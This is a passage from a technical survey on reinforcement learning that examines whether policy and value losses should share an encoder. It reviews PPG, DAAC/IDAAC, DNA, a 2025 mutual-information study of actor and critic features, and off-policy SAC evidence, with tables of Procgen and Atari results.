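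Alignment alone would not have predicted that stopping one predictor's gradient would do far more damage than stopping the other's, because both have the same cosine by definition. The measurement also covers only two reward-free losses in one agent, so it can't show whether an ordinary value gradient would align with self-prediction in SALE.

### Choosing which value loss reaches the encoder

Detaching an encoder from the agent's critic does not have to mean training it without any value loss. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, train features for goals with a value function that exists mainly for that purpose. It estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach goal $g$ from state $s$, using the inner product of two sets of features:

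$$V(s,g) = \psi(s)^\top \varphi(g)$$

The reward is −1 at each step until the agent reaches the goal. A separate algorithm then learns the policy, and in some cases its own value functions, from the goal features $\varphi(g)$. Gradients from these later losses do not enter $\varphi$, but in the image tasks they do train the convolutional encoders below it.

Park and colleagues used a second value function because the inner product is easy to turn into features but less suited to choosing actions. When they derived the policy directly from the inner product, results were worse in five of six tasks. In the sixth, a large maze, the direct method succeeded in 58% of attempts, compared with 28% when using the second value function.

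All the agents learned from the same fixed recordings. On 13 tasks with numerical states, the goal features raised average success from 34% to 41% with one policy-learning algorithm, from 33% to 39% with another, and from 20% to 23% with a third. These comparisons test the features as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of blocking the gradient.

Park and colleagues provide more direct evidence about routing through their tuning of two rival methods, one contrastive and one self-predictive. For each, they tried both letting the later losses train the goal features and blocking those gradients. They chose to block the gradients for the algorithm that learns values and the one that uses contrastive reinforcement learning, but to let them through for the one that imitates recorded actions. They do not publish the scores for the rejected settings, so the size of the difference is unknown.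 But their choice suggests that whether to detach an encoder depends on the loss above it, even when the encoder's own loss and the data stay the same.

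## One network or two for policy and value: PPG, IDAAC and DNA (2020–2022)

Sharing an encoder between the policy and value function can hurt a PPO agent, even though PPO's policy loss sends no gradient through the critic. Between 2020 and 2022, three papers gave PPO's policy and value function separate networks, and all three reported better results than ordinary PPO. The methods differ in whether they also train the policy's encoder to predict values. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) does. IDAAC keeps the value loss out of that encoder, on the grounds that predicting values encourages an agent to memorise its training levels. DNA trains the encoder to predict values, as PPG does, but separates the networks mainly because policy gradients are much noisier than value gradients.

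### The cost of a shared encoder

PPO limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. If $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the policy loss is

$$L_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

When $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage $A$ stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. The value loss has no such limit, so in a shared encoder only the coefficient $c_V$ controls how strongly it changes the features the policy uses.

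*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) argues that the two losses can interfere even when this coefficient is well chosen. Sharing a network also practically forces both losses to train on the same data for the same number of passes. In the paper's Procgen tests, PPO did best with three passes over each batch. With the two losses separated, one pass was nearly always enough for the policy, which suggests that PPO's extra passes mainly help the value function.

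Giving PPO separate policy and value networks, with no other change, made it much worse on Procgen. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) say it showed no sign of progress on many of the games. The policy loss alone evidently did not train a good image encoder there, so a separate policy network needs another training signal.

### How PPG works

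PPG supplies that signal in occasional bursts. With its default settings, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent plays 256 copies of the game for 256 steps each.
2. The policy network trains on the policy loss for one pass over this batch, and a separate value network trains on the value loss for one pass. The agent stores the observations and their value targets.
3. The agent repeats these two steps until it has done them 32 times. This is the policy phase.
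4. In the auxiliary phase, the agent records its current action probabilities for all the stored observations. It then trains the policy network to predict the stored value targets, for six passes, while a penalty discourages changes to those probabilities. The value network also gets six more passes.

The policy network's loss in the auxiliary phase is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\pi(o) - V_{\text{targ}})^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

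where $V_\pi$ is an extra value head on the policy network and $\beta$ is 1. The agent uses this head only to train features. The KL term is zero when the phase begins and grows as the action probabilities drift. Moving a choice between two actions from 50/50 to 60/40, for example, adds about 0.02 to the loss, so it pays only if it reduces the value term by more than that.

The settings imply that in each cycle the policy network takes 256 gradient steps on the policy loss and 3,072 on the joint loss, so most updates to its encoder come from value distillation.

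### PPG's results and ablations

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPG for 100 million steps on each of the 16 Procgen games. It learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO agent in nearly every game. They report these results only as learning curves, but an appendix to *DNA* (2022) gives their agents' average normalised scores as 0.75 for PPG and 0.58 for PPO.

More distillation generally helped, up to about six passes per auxiliary phase. The extra passes could help by improving the policy's features or by making the value network more accurate. When Cobbe and colleagues moved the value network's extra training into the policy phase, the agent did only slightly worse. They conclude that sharing features matters more than value accuracy in Procgen, although they tested only moving the extra training, not removing it.

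Cobbe and colleagues also varied the length of the policy phase from 2 to 32 updates and found that performance suffered when auxiliary phases came too often. The listed settings keep the number of distillation steps per policy update constant, so the total amount of distillation does not explain this result. The researchers suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy despite the penalty.

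A version of PPG with one shared network did almost as well as the version with two. In the policy phase, a stop-gradient before the value head kept the value loss from training the shared layers. In the auxiliary phase, the value loss trained the whole network. One encoder can therefore serve both policy and value if the two losses train it in separate phases. But PPG also differs from PPO in how many passes over the data it makes for each loss, so its advantage over PPO does not isolate the harm from interference.

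### Why value prediction can reward memorisation

PPG's tests measured how quickly an agent learned, not how well it played unseen levels. Raileanu and Fergus argue that value prediction can hurt an agent's performance on new levels. Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels open with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50.

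The value of the opening scene is the reward discounted by the number of steps to the goal. With PPO's usual Procgen discount of $\gamma = 0.999$,

$$V_{24} = 10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76, \qquad V_{50} = 10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51$$

If a critic treats the scenes as equivalent, its best prediction is 9.64 for both, which is off by about 0.13 each time. It can reduce this error only by distinguishing the levels, for instance by predicting a higher value for a black background than for a blue one. With a shared encoder, the policy head also receives these background-colour features and may come to depend on them, even though they are irrelevant in a new level.

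Raileanu and Fergus propose predicting the advantage of an action instead. If the agent waits for one step and then plays perfectly, the reward arrives one step later, so the advantage of waiting is $(\gamma - 1)V$.

| Quantity | 24-step level | 50-step level | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, γ = 0.999 | 9.76 | 9.51 | 0.25 |
| Value, γ = 0.99 | 7.86 | 6.05 | 1.81 |
| Advantage of waiting, γ = 0.999 | −0.00976 | −0.00951 | 0.00025 |

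The advantages differ by the same proportion as the values, but their absolute difference is a thousand times smaller, so an encoder that doesn't represent it adds almost nothing to a squared-error loss.

At $\gamma = 0.999$, memorising levels improves the critic's accuracy fairly little if they differ only in length, but it can help much more if they also differ in difficulty. The PPO agents averaged 7.3 points on Ninja's training levels, so they failed in roughly a quarter of their attempts. If an agent always fails in some levels, the true value there is zero, and a critic can avoid large errors by recognising those levels.

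This kind of memorisation can help the critic. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows that a critic that cannot identify its environment learns the average value across environments, which makes advantages too high in easy environments and too low in hard ones. In the Ninja example, every action in the short level would look about 0.13 better than it is, and every action in the long one about 0.13 worse. This offset cancels out of a simple policy gradient when averaged over all actions, but it still adds noise to each batch. It may therefore be best if only the critic can identify the level.

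### DAAC and IDAAC

Raileanu and Fergus built this arrangement in an agent called DAAC, which has separate policy and value networks. The policy network has a second head that predicts the advantage of each action and is trained on targets computed with the value network. Gradients from the value loss never reach the policy's encoder, but the encoder still learns from reward through the policy loss and the advantage loss.

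IDAAC adds a loss that discourages the policy's encoder from tracking progress through a level. A small network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from one episode and learns to predict which came first. The encoder learns to produce features from which the discriminator can predict the order no better than chance.

Raileanu and Fergus trained each agent on 200 levels of every Procgen game for 25 million steps, then tested it on the full range of levels. The table gives average scores relative to PPO, over ten runs. UCB-DrAC is an earlier agent that uses image augmentation.

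| Agent | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The paper claims the best results on both the training and test levels, but PPG ranks first on the training levels in the paper's own table. IDAAC's extra loss added only 1.4 points to DAAC's test score, and the standard deviations were around 6. Nearly all of the improvement over PPO therefore came from DAAC's design.

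The averages hide large differences between games. Each cell below gives the training score followed by the test score.

| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Chaser | 4.1 / 3.5 | 10.7 / 9.8 | 7.5 / 6.8 |

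Climber fits the memorisation argument best. PPG and IDAAC did equally well on the training levels, but PPG's score fell by almost three-quarters on the test levels, to half of PPO's. But in StarPilot and Chaser, PPG did much better than IDAAC on the test levels, even though it distils values into its policy network.

IDAAC had the higher test score in 11 of the 16 games, but most of its lead in the average comes from BigFish and Plunder. Without those two games, IDAAC's published scores average about 134% of PPO's, compared with 131% for PPG and 130% for DAAC. IDAAC's advantage in Plunder was just as clear on the training levels, so better generalisation cannot be the main reason for it.

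One ablation of DAAC replaced its advantage head with a value head. Another added an advantage head to ordinary PPO, whose shared encoder still received value gradients. DAAC beat both in most games. Raileanu and Fergus take this as evidence that value gradients cause overfitting, but overfitting does not explain why both ablations also scored lower than DAAC on the training levels.

### Value accuracy and generalisation

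Raileanu and Fergus also looked for a direct link between accurate values and poor generalisation. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents trained on more levels had higher test scores but less accurate values, as measured by value loss.

This correlation is weak evidence of causation. Extra levels make values harder to memorise, and they also give the policy more variety to learn from. Both effects could occur even if the value loss did not harm the policy.

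The pattern of values within a level gives better evidence that critics memorise. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal, although the screen did not show how far away the goal was. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. The trend also appeared in DAAC's value network, but not in its advantage estimates.

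To see whether this affected the policy's features, Raileanu and Fergus changed the backgrounds in 1,000 observations from each of three games. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG agents trained on the same number of levels. The change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods, but Raileanu and Fergus consider this result inconclusive because several Procgen actions have the same effect. The test therefore doesn't show that the PPO and PPG agents' greater dependence on the background affected how they acted.

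### Gradient noise

Aitchison and Sweetser, in *DNA*, give a different reason to separate the networks. They measured how noisy each loss's gradient is, using

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}{\|G\|}$$

where $G$ is the true gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. In three Atari games, $\sigma$ averaged 220.5 for the policy loss and 17.5 for the value loss at the end of training, a ratio of 12.6.

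Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides the gradient noise by $\sqrt{B}$. DNA uses batches of 2,048 for the policy, which leaves noise about 4.9 times as large as the true gradient, and batches of 512 for values, which leaves noise about 0.8 times as large. A policy batch would need roughly 160 times as many examples as a value batch to be equally reliable. This helps explain why the policy loss by itself trained such a poor encoder in Procgen, though the noise was measured in Atari.

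Aitchison and Sweetser showed in a small experiment how noise in one task can harm another. They trained networks to learn a sine and a cosine function from noisy data. When they added enough noise to the sine data, a network that learned both functions also became worse at the cosine. Two separate networks avoided this problem, but so did a shared network with fewer layers, so the effect depends on the architecture.

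DNA trains its policy and value networks separately, then distills values into the policy network after every batch. Like PPG, it uses a KL penalty to preserve the policy. Its distillation targets are the value network's estimates, which are less noisy than the returns PPG uses. PPG's stored targets also come from up to 32 successive policies, so its extra head learns a mixture of their values.

The table shows what happened when Aitchison and Sweetser removed parts of DNA. The score combines results from five Atari games.

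| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| No distillation | 226 |
| Policy batches of 512 instead of 2,048 | 195 |
| Same return estimates for policy and value | 191 |
| Basic PPO with one network | 81 |

Removing distillation reduced DNA's performance by only 10%, so a separate policy network could learn useful features in Atari without any gradient from values. A policy network trained this way failed in Procgen. One possible reason for the difference is that DNA's Atari encoder is much smaller than the 15-layer one common in Procgen research. Basic PPO also lacks several of DNA's other changes, so the table does not isolate the benefit of having two networks.

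It is also unclear how much the content of the distillation targets matters. In a preliminary test with one run per game, *DNA* found that training the policy network to predict a random projection also beat no distillation. If that result holds up, part of the gain from distillation may come from training on any low-noise target rather than from information about value.

DNA clearly beat both PPO and PPG on the five Atari games. On Procgen it averaged 0.65, below PPG's 0.75, but these averages come from only one run per game. Aitchison and Sweetser attribute PPG's higher Procgen score to its large store of past experience, which covers more of the varied levels.

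### Sharing only part of the encoder

The actor and critic can also share the early layers of an encoder but have separate later layers. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) compared four degrees of sharing in an encoder with 15 convolutional layers, using the same 200-level Procgen test as Raileanu and Fergus.

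| Design | Shared layers | Total layers | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

Late separation had the best median across the 16 games and the best interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Early separation did worse than late separation, even though it gives the policy more layers of its own.

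Nafi and colleagues attribute this partly to the isolation of the policy's layers. Ten of them receive only the noisy policy gradient with early separation, compared with five with late separation, where the value loss helps train the rest. The fully separated design uses an advantage head like DAAC's to avoid this problem. Adding such a head to the early-separation design helped in only some of the four games tested, as did training policy and value in separate phases.

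The four designs differ in more than their degree of sharing, since the fully separate design also has that extra head and its own training schedule. Its success in a particular game could come from any of these differences.

Plunder was the one game in which only full separation worked. An on-screen timer shows how much of the episode remains, so a critic can estimate value without memorising the level. Saliency maps suggest that the late-separation policy responded to the whole timer bar, while the fully separated one responded to the end of the bar and to enemy ships. Nafi and colleagues think the value loss drew the policy's features towards the timer. If so, the interference came from a genuine cue to value, which could explain why IDAAC's advantage over PPO in Plunder was as large on the training levels as on the test levels.

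### The unresolved dispute

PPG improves a policy by distilling value information into its features, while IDAAC improves one by keeping the value loss out of them. The methods have different goals, but that explains only part of this contrast. PPG also scored 52% higher than PPO when tested on the full range of levels, so distilling values does not as a rule ruin generalisation.

The closest comparison is the DAAC ablation that replaced the advantage head with a value head. Predicting advantages worked better, but the agent with the value head learned to predict values during every policy update. Cobbe and colleagues had found that frequent distillation hurts performance, so the ablation may have tested value prediction under poor conditions. Putting an advantage head into PPG's auxiliary phase would change the target without changing the timing, but none of the three papers tested this.

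*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) follows IDAAC's argument and adopts DAAC's separate networks and advantage head because its agent has to work on new tasks. In 2025, Garcin and colleagues proposed an explanation of the dispute based on the information each encoder retains.

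## What separated actors and critics encode: a mutual-information study (2025)

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO and two related agents with either one shared encoder or two separate ones, then measured what information the features contained about the game. In PPO, when the encoders were separate, the actor's features contained less information about which level the agent was playing, and the critic's contained more. This is consistent with the case for IDAAC, which keeps value gradients out of the policy's encoder. But the actor's features also contained more information about value, even though no value gradient reached them. The most likely cause is that the critic changed which observations the agent collected.

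### Four kinds of information

The study measures the mutual information $I$ between an encoder's features $Z$ and four other quantities.

| Quantity | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Level information, $I(Z;L)$ | The features identify which training level $L$ the agent is playing |
| Value information, $I(Z;V)$ | The features predict $V$, the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect |
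| Action information, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | The features before and after a step identify the action $A$ that the agent took |
| Next-step information, $I(Z;Z')$ | The features make it easy to tell the next features $Z'$ from those of an unrelated moment |

Level information matters because it limits how badly an agent can overfit. Building on an earlier result, Garcin and colleagues show that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on the full range of levels is at most

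$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and no state's value is larger than $D/2$ in size. If the actor's features contained no level information, the agent would do equally well on new and familiar levels. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it responds slowly: a 20% cut in level information lowers the limit by 11%.

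### The assembly-line example

The paper uses an imaginary game to argue that actors and critics need different features. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Levels differ in the type, number and order of parts.

The actor needs only two distinct features, one for parts it should accept and one for parts it should reject. The critic needs to predict the reward still to come, which under perfect play depends on how many parts are left. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision, 0 for a mistake and no discounting, a level with three parts looks like this:

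| Parts left | Current part | Actor's feature | Critic's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Accept | 3 |
| 3 | Defective | Reject | 3 |
| 2 | Good | Accept | 2 |
| 2 | Defective | Reject | 2 |
| 1 | Good | Accept | 1 |
| 1 | Defective | Reject | 1 |

The critic's features are useless for choosing actions because they don't distinguish good parts from defective ones. If half of all parts are defective, the best policy for an agent with only these features is to reject everything, which keeps the episode going but earns 1.5 on average instead of 3. If a tenth are defective, the agent does better by accepting everything, but still earns only about 2.4.

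The example also shows how the four quantities should differ. The actor's feature determines the action but is unrelated to the next part, so action information is high and next-step information is zero. The critic's next feature is easy to predict from its current one, since 2 always follows 3. The critic's features also carry information about the level, because only long levels have high values. Even the best actor's features can carry a little information about the level. If one level has unusually many defective parts, each "reject" is weak evidence that the agent is playing it.

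Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared encoder generally can't be optimal for both actor and critic. This depends on their definition of an optimal encoder, which must have the smallest set of features that still allows the lowest possible loss. A shared encoder with six distinct features, one for each row of the table, would give both heads everything they need and fall short of optimal only because it is too large. Sharing can still cause problems in practice, because a real encoder may lack the capacity for both sets of features, and the policy head may come to rely on level information it doesn't need, as with the background colours in Ninja.

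### Changes after the split

The main experiments used Procgen, with the same number of training levels and steps as Raileanu and Fergus's tests. The table shows how PPO's features changed relative to those of a shared encoder.

| Quantity | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level information | −20% | +35% |
| Value information | +37% | +41% |
| Action information | +23% | −48% |
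| Next-step information | −96% | +324% |

These changes match the example, except for the actor's gain in value information. The largest difference is in next-step information, where the critic's features ended up with roughly 100 times as much as the actor's.

PPO's policy loss does little to preserve next-step information, even though an actor can evidently use it. ATC and SALE train encoders to match or predict what comes next, and their actors perform well with the resulting features.

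Some earlier work also aimed for "Markov" features, meaning that the current features and action are enough to predict what follows. Garcin and colleagues prove that features have this property under the current policy if they keep all the action information and next-step information in the underlying states. After the split, each encoder gained one of these two kinds of information and lost some of the other. The sum of the two had no significant correlation with the agent's score, so Markov features don't seem necessary for good play.

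Two encoders have twice as many parameters as one, so the researchers also trained PPO agents of several sizes. An agent with separate encoders outperformed an agent with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters, which rules out extra capacity as the main reason for its advantage.

The training schedule is harder to rule out as a cause of some of the changes in the table. The shared agent made three passes over each batch for both losses, while the separate agent made one pass for the policy and nine for the value function. The researchers also found specialised actors and critics in Brax, a set of simulated robot tasks to which they added distracting videos. Both networks made one pass there, so the unequal number of passes cannot be the only cause of the specialisation.

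The schedule might also explain why separation improved scores on both training and test levels in this study, while simply splitting PPO's networks failed in Raileanu and Fergus's tests.

The amount and variety of data matter too. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, trained PPO on ten Atari games. Separate networks collapsed with the default of eight parallel copies of the game, and doubling the number prevented this. The Procgen agents had 64 copies, which gave them 16 times as many observations per batch as the Atari default.

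More copies also mean more varied data. Mayor and colleagues tested the effect of variety alone, without separating the networks, by comparing 128 copies that each ran for 8 steps with 8 copies that each ran for 128. The batches were the same size, but the 128 copies covered more of the game and led to higher scores.

### Value information without a value gradient

After the encoders were separated, the amount of value information in the actor's features rose by 37%, almost as much as in the critic's. This is surprising because the value loss no longer reaches the actor's encoder, and the assembly-line example suggests that an actor has little use for value information.

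The actor and critic had separate optimisers, so their only remaining link was the advantage in the policy loss, which PPO computes from the critic's estimates. Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations:

- Data collection. The critic steers the policy towards observations that contain more value information. The actor's features then contain more of it too, even if the encoder extracts no larger share.
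- Knowledge transfer. The advantages carry some of the critic's knowledge into the actor's encoder through the policy gradient, so the encoder learns to extract a larger share.

The formula for the advantage shows how a critic could steer a policy. PPO usually adds up a series of one-step errors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(o_{t+1}) - \hat V(o_t)$$

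where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\lambda$ controls how far the sum relies on real rewards. The study used $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. If the critic overrates only the next observation by 1 point, the action that leads there looks 0.05 points better than it is. If it overrates each of the next ten observations by 1 point, the action looks 0.40 points better. The policy then takes that action more often and collects more of those observations. This explains how a critic can influence the data, but not why its influence should favour observations that are informative about value. The paper does not derive that part.

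To compare the two explanations, the researchers measured what they call compression efficiency, the share of the information in the observations that an encoder's features retain, capped at 100%. If knowledge transfer is the explanation, the actor's encoder should retain a larger share of the value information. If data collection alone is the explanation, that share should stay steady and the observations should contain more value information. The table gives the results for PPO with standard errors.

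| Encoder | Share of level information | Share of value information |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 65.2% ± 3 | 89.3% ± 2 |
| Separate actor | 52.3% ± 3 | 90.1% ± 4 |
| Separate critic | 88.4% ± 2 | 93.7% ± 3 |

The fraction of the observations' value information that the actor's features captured hardly changed, but the observations contained more of it. The published averages imply an increase of about 36%, which accounts for nearly all of the 37% gain in value information in the actor's features. The critic's figures imply a similar increase of 34%. Better extraction alone could not have produced the gain, because the shared encoder already extracted 89% of the value information, and extracting all of it would have raised the total by only 12%.

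The policy doesn't choose which level it plays, so the level information in the observations stayed about the same. The share of it that the actor encoded fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, a relative drop of 20%, which matches the change in the actor's features. Splitting PPO therefore seems to have changed the actor's level information through the encoder and its value information through the data.

Better play could also have raised the value information in the observations. If an agent never earns a reward, its return is always zero, so its observations contain no information about differences in value. The separate agent scored higher than the shared one, so it may have seen more varied returns even without steering by the critic.

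Experiments that changed only the critic's training help answer this objection. One gave the critic an auxiliary loss, MICo, that makes distances between features reflect differences in value. In most cases, this raised both the value information and the next-step information in the observations. PPO's score fell, so better play cannot explain the change. Another experiment also trained the critic to predict the environment's dynamics, which raised the action information in the observations. In both experiments, the policy collected observations with more of the information that the critic's extra loss favoured.

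But these experiments don't completely rule out knowledge transfer. When MICo was applied to the critic, the actor's share of level information rose significantly, from 52.3% to 60.4%. Since the policy has little influence on the level information in the observations, the actor's encoder must have changed. The critic's advantages could have caused this directly, or the encoder could have learned different features because it trained on different observations. Compression efficiency at the end of training can't show which explanation is right. The standard errors are also large enough that the actor's share of value information could have changed by several points.

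Garcin and colleagues report that the critic's influence on data collection generally lowered scores. In PPO, applying MICo to the critic hurt performance, and adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference. Using both improved performance sharply, and the value information in the observations fell. The researchers suggest that the actor's advantage-prediction loss cancelled the critic's influence.

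### Batch diversity and value distillation

Splitting PPO's encoder removes value gradients from the actor's features and improves the agent. PPG restores those gradients through value distillation, with four times as many value updates to the actor's encoder as shared PPO, yet it improves the agent further. Garcin and colleagues argue that the data explains why value gradients help in one case and not the other. Shared PPO trains on one batch of 16,384 observations at a time, while PPG's auxiliary phase pools 32 such batches, or 524,288 observations.

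Their explanation divides value information into a part that holds across levels and a part that depends on knowing the level:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V|L)}_{\text{holds across levels}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L|V)}_{\text{specific to levels}}$$

Suppose two levels are equally common. In one, the value is 9 near the goal and 7 far from it, and in the other it is 5 near and 3 far. A feature that identifies the level provides one bit of information about the value, all of it specific to those two levels. A feature that shows whether the goal is near also provides one bit, but this bit would be useful in a new level too.

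A value loss can encourage features that distinguish levels or features that work across them. Telling levels apart may be an easy way to reduce the error in a batch with little variety, but Garcin and colleagues expect larger, more varied batches to favour features that work across levels. On this account, value distillation helps in PPG because PPG uses large batches, and it may hurt an agent that predicts values from one small batch at a time.

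The study varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase while keeping the number of gradient updates the same. The extra updates accounted for most of the rise in the actor's information about the level, whatever the amount of data. Value information and scores rose only when the dataset was large and varied.

The experiment repeats one from *PPG Reloaded* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested PPG on all 16 Procgen games. That study found that PPG's success depended on data diversity and on the penalty that preserves the policy, not on how often the agent distils values or how many times it reuses data for the value function. With both in place, PPG kept its high performance while using about as much compute as PPO.

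These results suggest a new explanation for two earlier findings. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG did worse when auxiliary phases came too often. Frequent phases also leave less time to collect data between them, so the cause could have been a lack of variety in the data. In the DAAC ablation with a value head, the policy network learned values from a single batch at a time, so its poor result may also have come from too little data.

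The evidence that large batches favour features that work across levels is still indirect. The researchers tracked the totals $I(Z;V)$ and $I(Z;L)$, but their conclusion is about $I(Z;V|L)$. Value information can rise while level information stays constant if the level information already in the features becomes more closely related to value.

The PPG results also show that less level information doesn't always mean better generalisation. PPG's separate actor extracted 75.5% of the available level information, compared with 52.3% for PPO's, yet PPG generalised better. Splitting the encoder raised the actor's share in PPG from 70.0% to 75.5%. It didn't significantly lower the share in DCPG, a PPG variant that trains on delayed value targets, introduced in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022).

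When Garcin and colleagues trained the actor with an added loss for predicting the environment's dynamics, scores improved only in the two algorithms with large batches. This result is clearer support for the argument about batches.

| Algorithm | Actor's share of level information | Share with dynamics prediction | Scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.3% | 61.3% | No |
| PPG | 75.5% | 71.2% | Yes |
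| DCPG | 76.4% | 69.9% | Yes |

The same loss made the actor's features more specific to levels in PPO and less so in the other two, though the change in PPG was not statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that an auxiliary loss's target matters less than whether the resulting features hold across levels. This would fit the preliminary result in *DNA* that even a random projection was a useful distillation target. But the target still has some effect. Applying MICo to the actor generally lowered scores, and in PPO it raised the actor's share of level information to 84.7%.

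Data augmentation improved training and test scores in all three algorithms but barely changed any of the four quantities. The four quantities must therefore miss some of what makes features useful, perhaps how easily a small head can read the information.

### Errors in the measurements

The action results show how badly the estimator can underestimate the information in images. According to the changes reported for PPO, the actor's features contained about 2.4 times as much action information as the critic's. Both encoders process the same observations, and the critic's features contained 85.6% of the action information in them, so the actor's would contain about 200%, which is impossible. The cap reduced this to the published 99.9%.

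The level and value results pass the same check, because for both, the ratio between the actor's and critic's shares agrees with the ratio between their total amounts. The main findings about level and value therefore seem more reliable than those about action, although a check on averages could miss errors in individual games.

A remaining concern is that the estimator compares images by their distance across all pixels, so a change of background counts for much more than a small enemy moving closer. If an agent reached scenes where the background indicated value better, the measured information about value would rise even if the total information in the images did not.

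Measurements at the end of training also don't show how the features developed. The critic might influence the data throughout training or only once its estimates are accurate. Its effect on the actor's encoder might come from an early period when the agent saw very different observations.

### Off-policy agents

PPO, PPG and DCPG are mainly on-policy algorithms, which train on recent experience and then discard it. Garcin and colleagues suggest extending the work to off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which learn from a long record of past experience. No published study appears to have repeated their measurements on an off-policy agent.

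The results might not carry over to SAC. The gradient for SAC's actor passes through the critic's estimate of each action, so knowledge can transfer from critic to actor more directly than through PPO's advantages. SAC's replay buffer also keeps observations from older policies, so influencing the current policy would change the training data more slowly.

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) provide the closest off-policy evidence in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, where they swapped the data that agents learn from. They trained SAC agents with separate actors and critics on DeepMind Control tasks and shrank the actor to as little as 1% of its normal number of weights. Smaller actors scored lower, and their critics overfitted more even though the critics stayed the same size.

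Much of the damage came from the data that smaller actors collected. A full-sized actor did worse when it trained on experience from a smaller actor, and the smallest actor generally improved as it trained on more experience from a full-sized one. But the smallest actor sometimes got worse again when it trained only on the full-sized actor's experience. Mastikhina and colleagues suspect a known problem in which agents learn poorly from data they did not help collect.

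SAC normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which was too low when the actor was small. Using the average or the higher estimate instead also raised scores, often considerably. This fits the idea that the critic affects which data the agent collects, but the change also alters the value targets and the policy gradient, so better data may not be the only reason.

The evidence is weaker for agents that learn from images. Mastikhina and colleagues repeated the tests with a version of DrQ that had separate encoders. Swapping the data had no pronounced effect, and changing how the critics' estimates were combined helped less than it had in SAC. They did not measure the information in the features, so their results don't show whether an off-policy critic steers its actor towards observations that are informative about value.

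Later writers have mostly cited the 2025 study for its broader point that actors and critics benefit from different features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shared encoder may suit the policy poorly if the value loss dominates, and may produce inaccurate values if the policy loss dominates. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* cites the study when discussing the collapse of its off-policy agent. Its stable agents, some with separate transformers and some with shared ones, could be used to repeat the 2025 study's comparison off-policy, but the paper reports their scores and gradient sizes, not the information in their features.

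## What policy and value gradients change in pretrained encoders (2023–2026)

Policy and value gradients can adapt a pretrained encoder's features to a new task, but they can also damage them, a risk that doesn't arise when an encoder starts from random weights and has no useful features to lose. In *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, Arnold and Sha (2023) studied both effects by transferring pretrained encoders to new tasks and either freezing them or fine-tuning them with the agent's losses.

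### When a frozen encoder fails

The experiments used three kinds of task. In MSR Jump, a simple game, a block moves right and has to jump over an obstacle. A PPO agent pretrained the encoder on 70 obstacle positions, and a new agent then faced 70 others, each shifted by two pixels horizontally and vertically. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the encoder was transferred between two tasks with the same robot, such as walker_walk and walker_run. In Habitat, a simulator of photorealistic indoor scenes, agents learned to navigate using an encoder pretrained to classify photographs.

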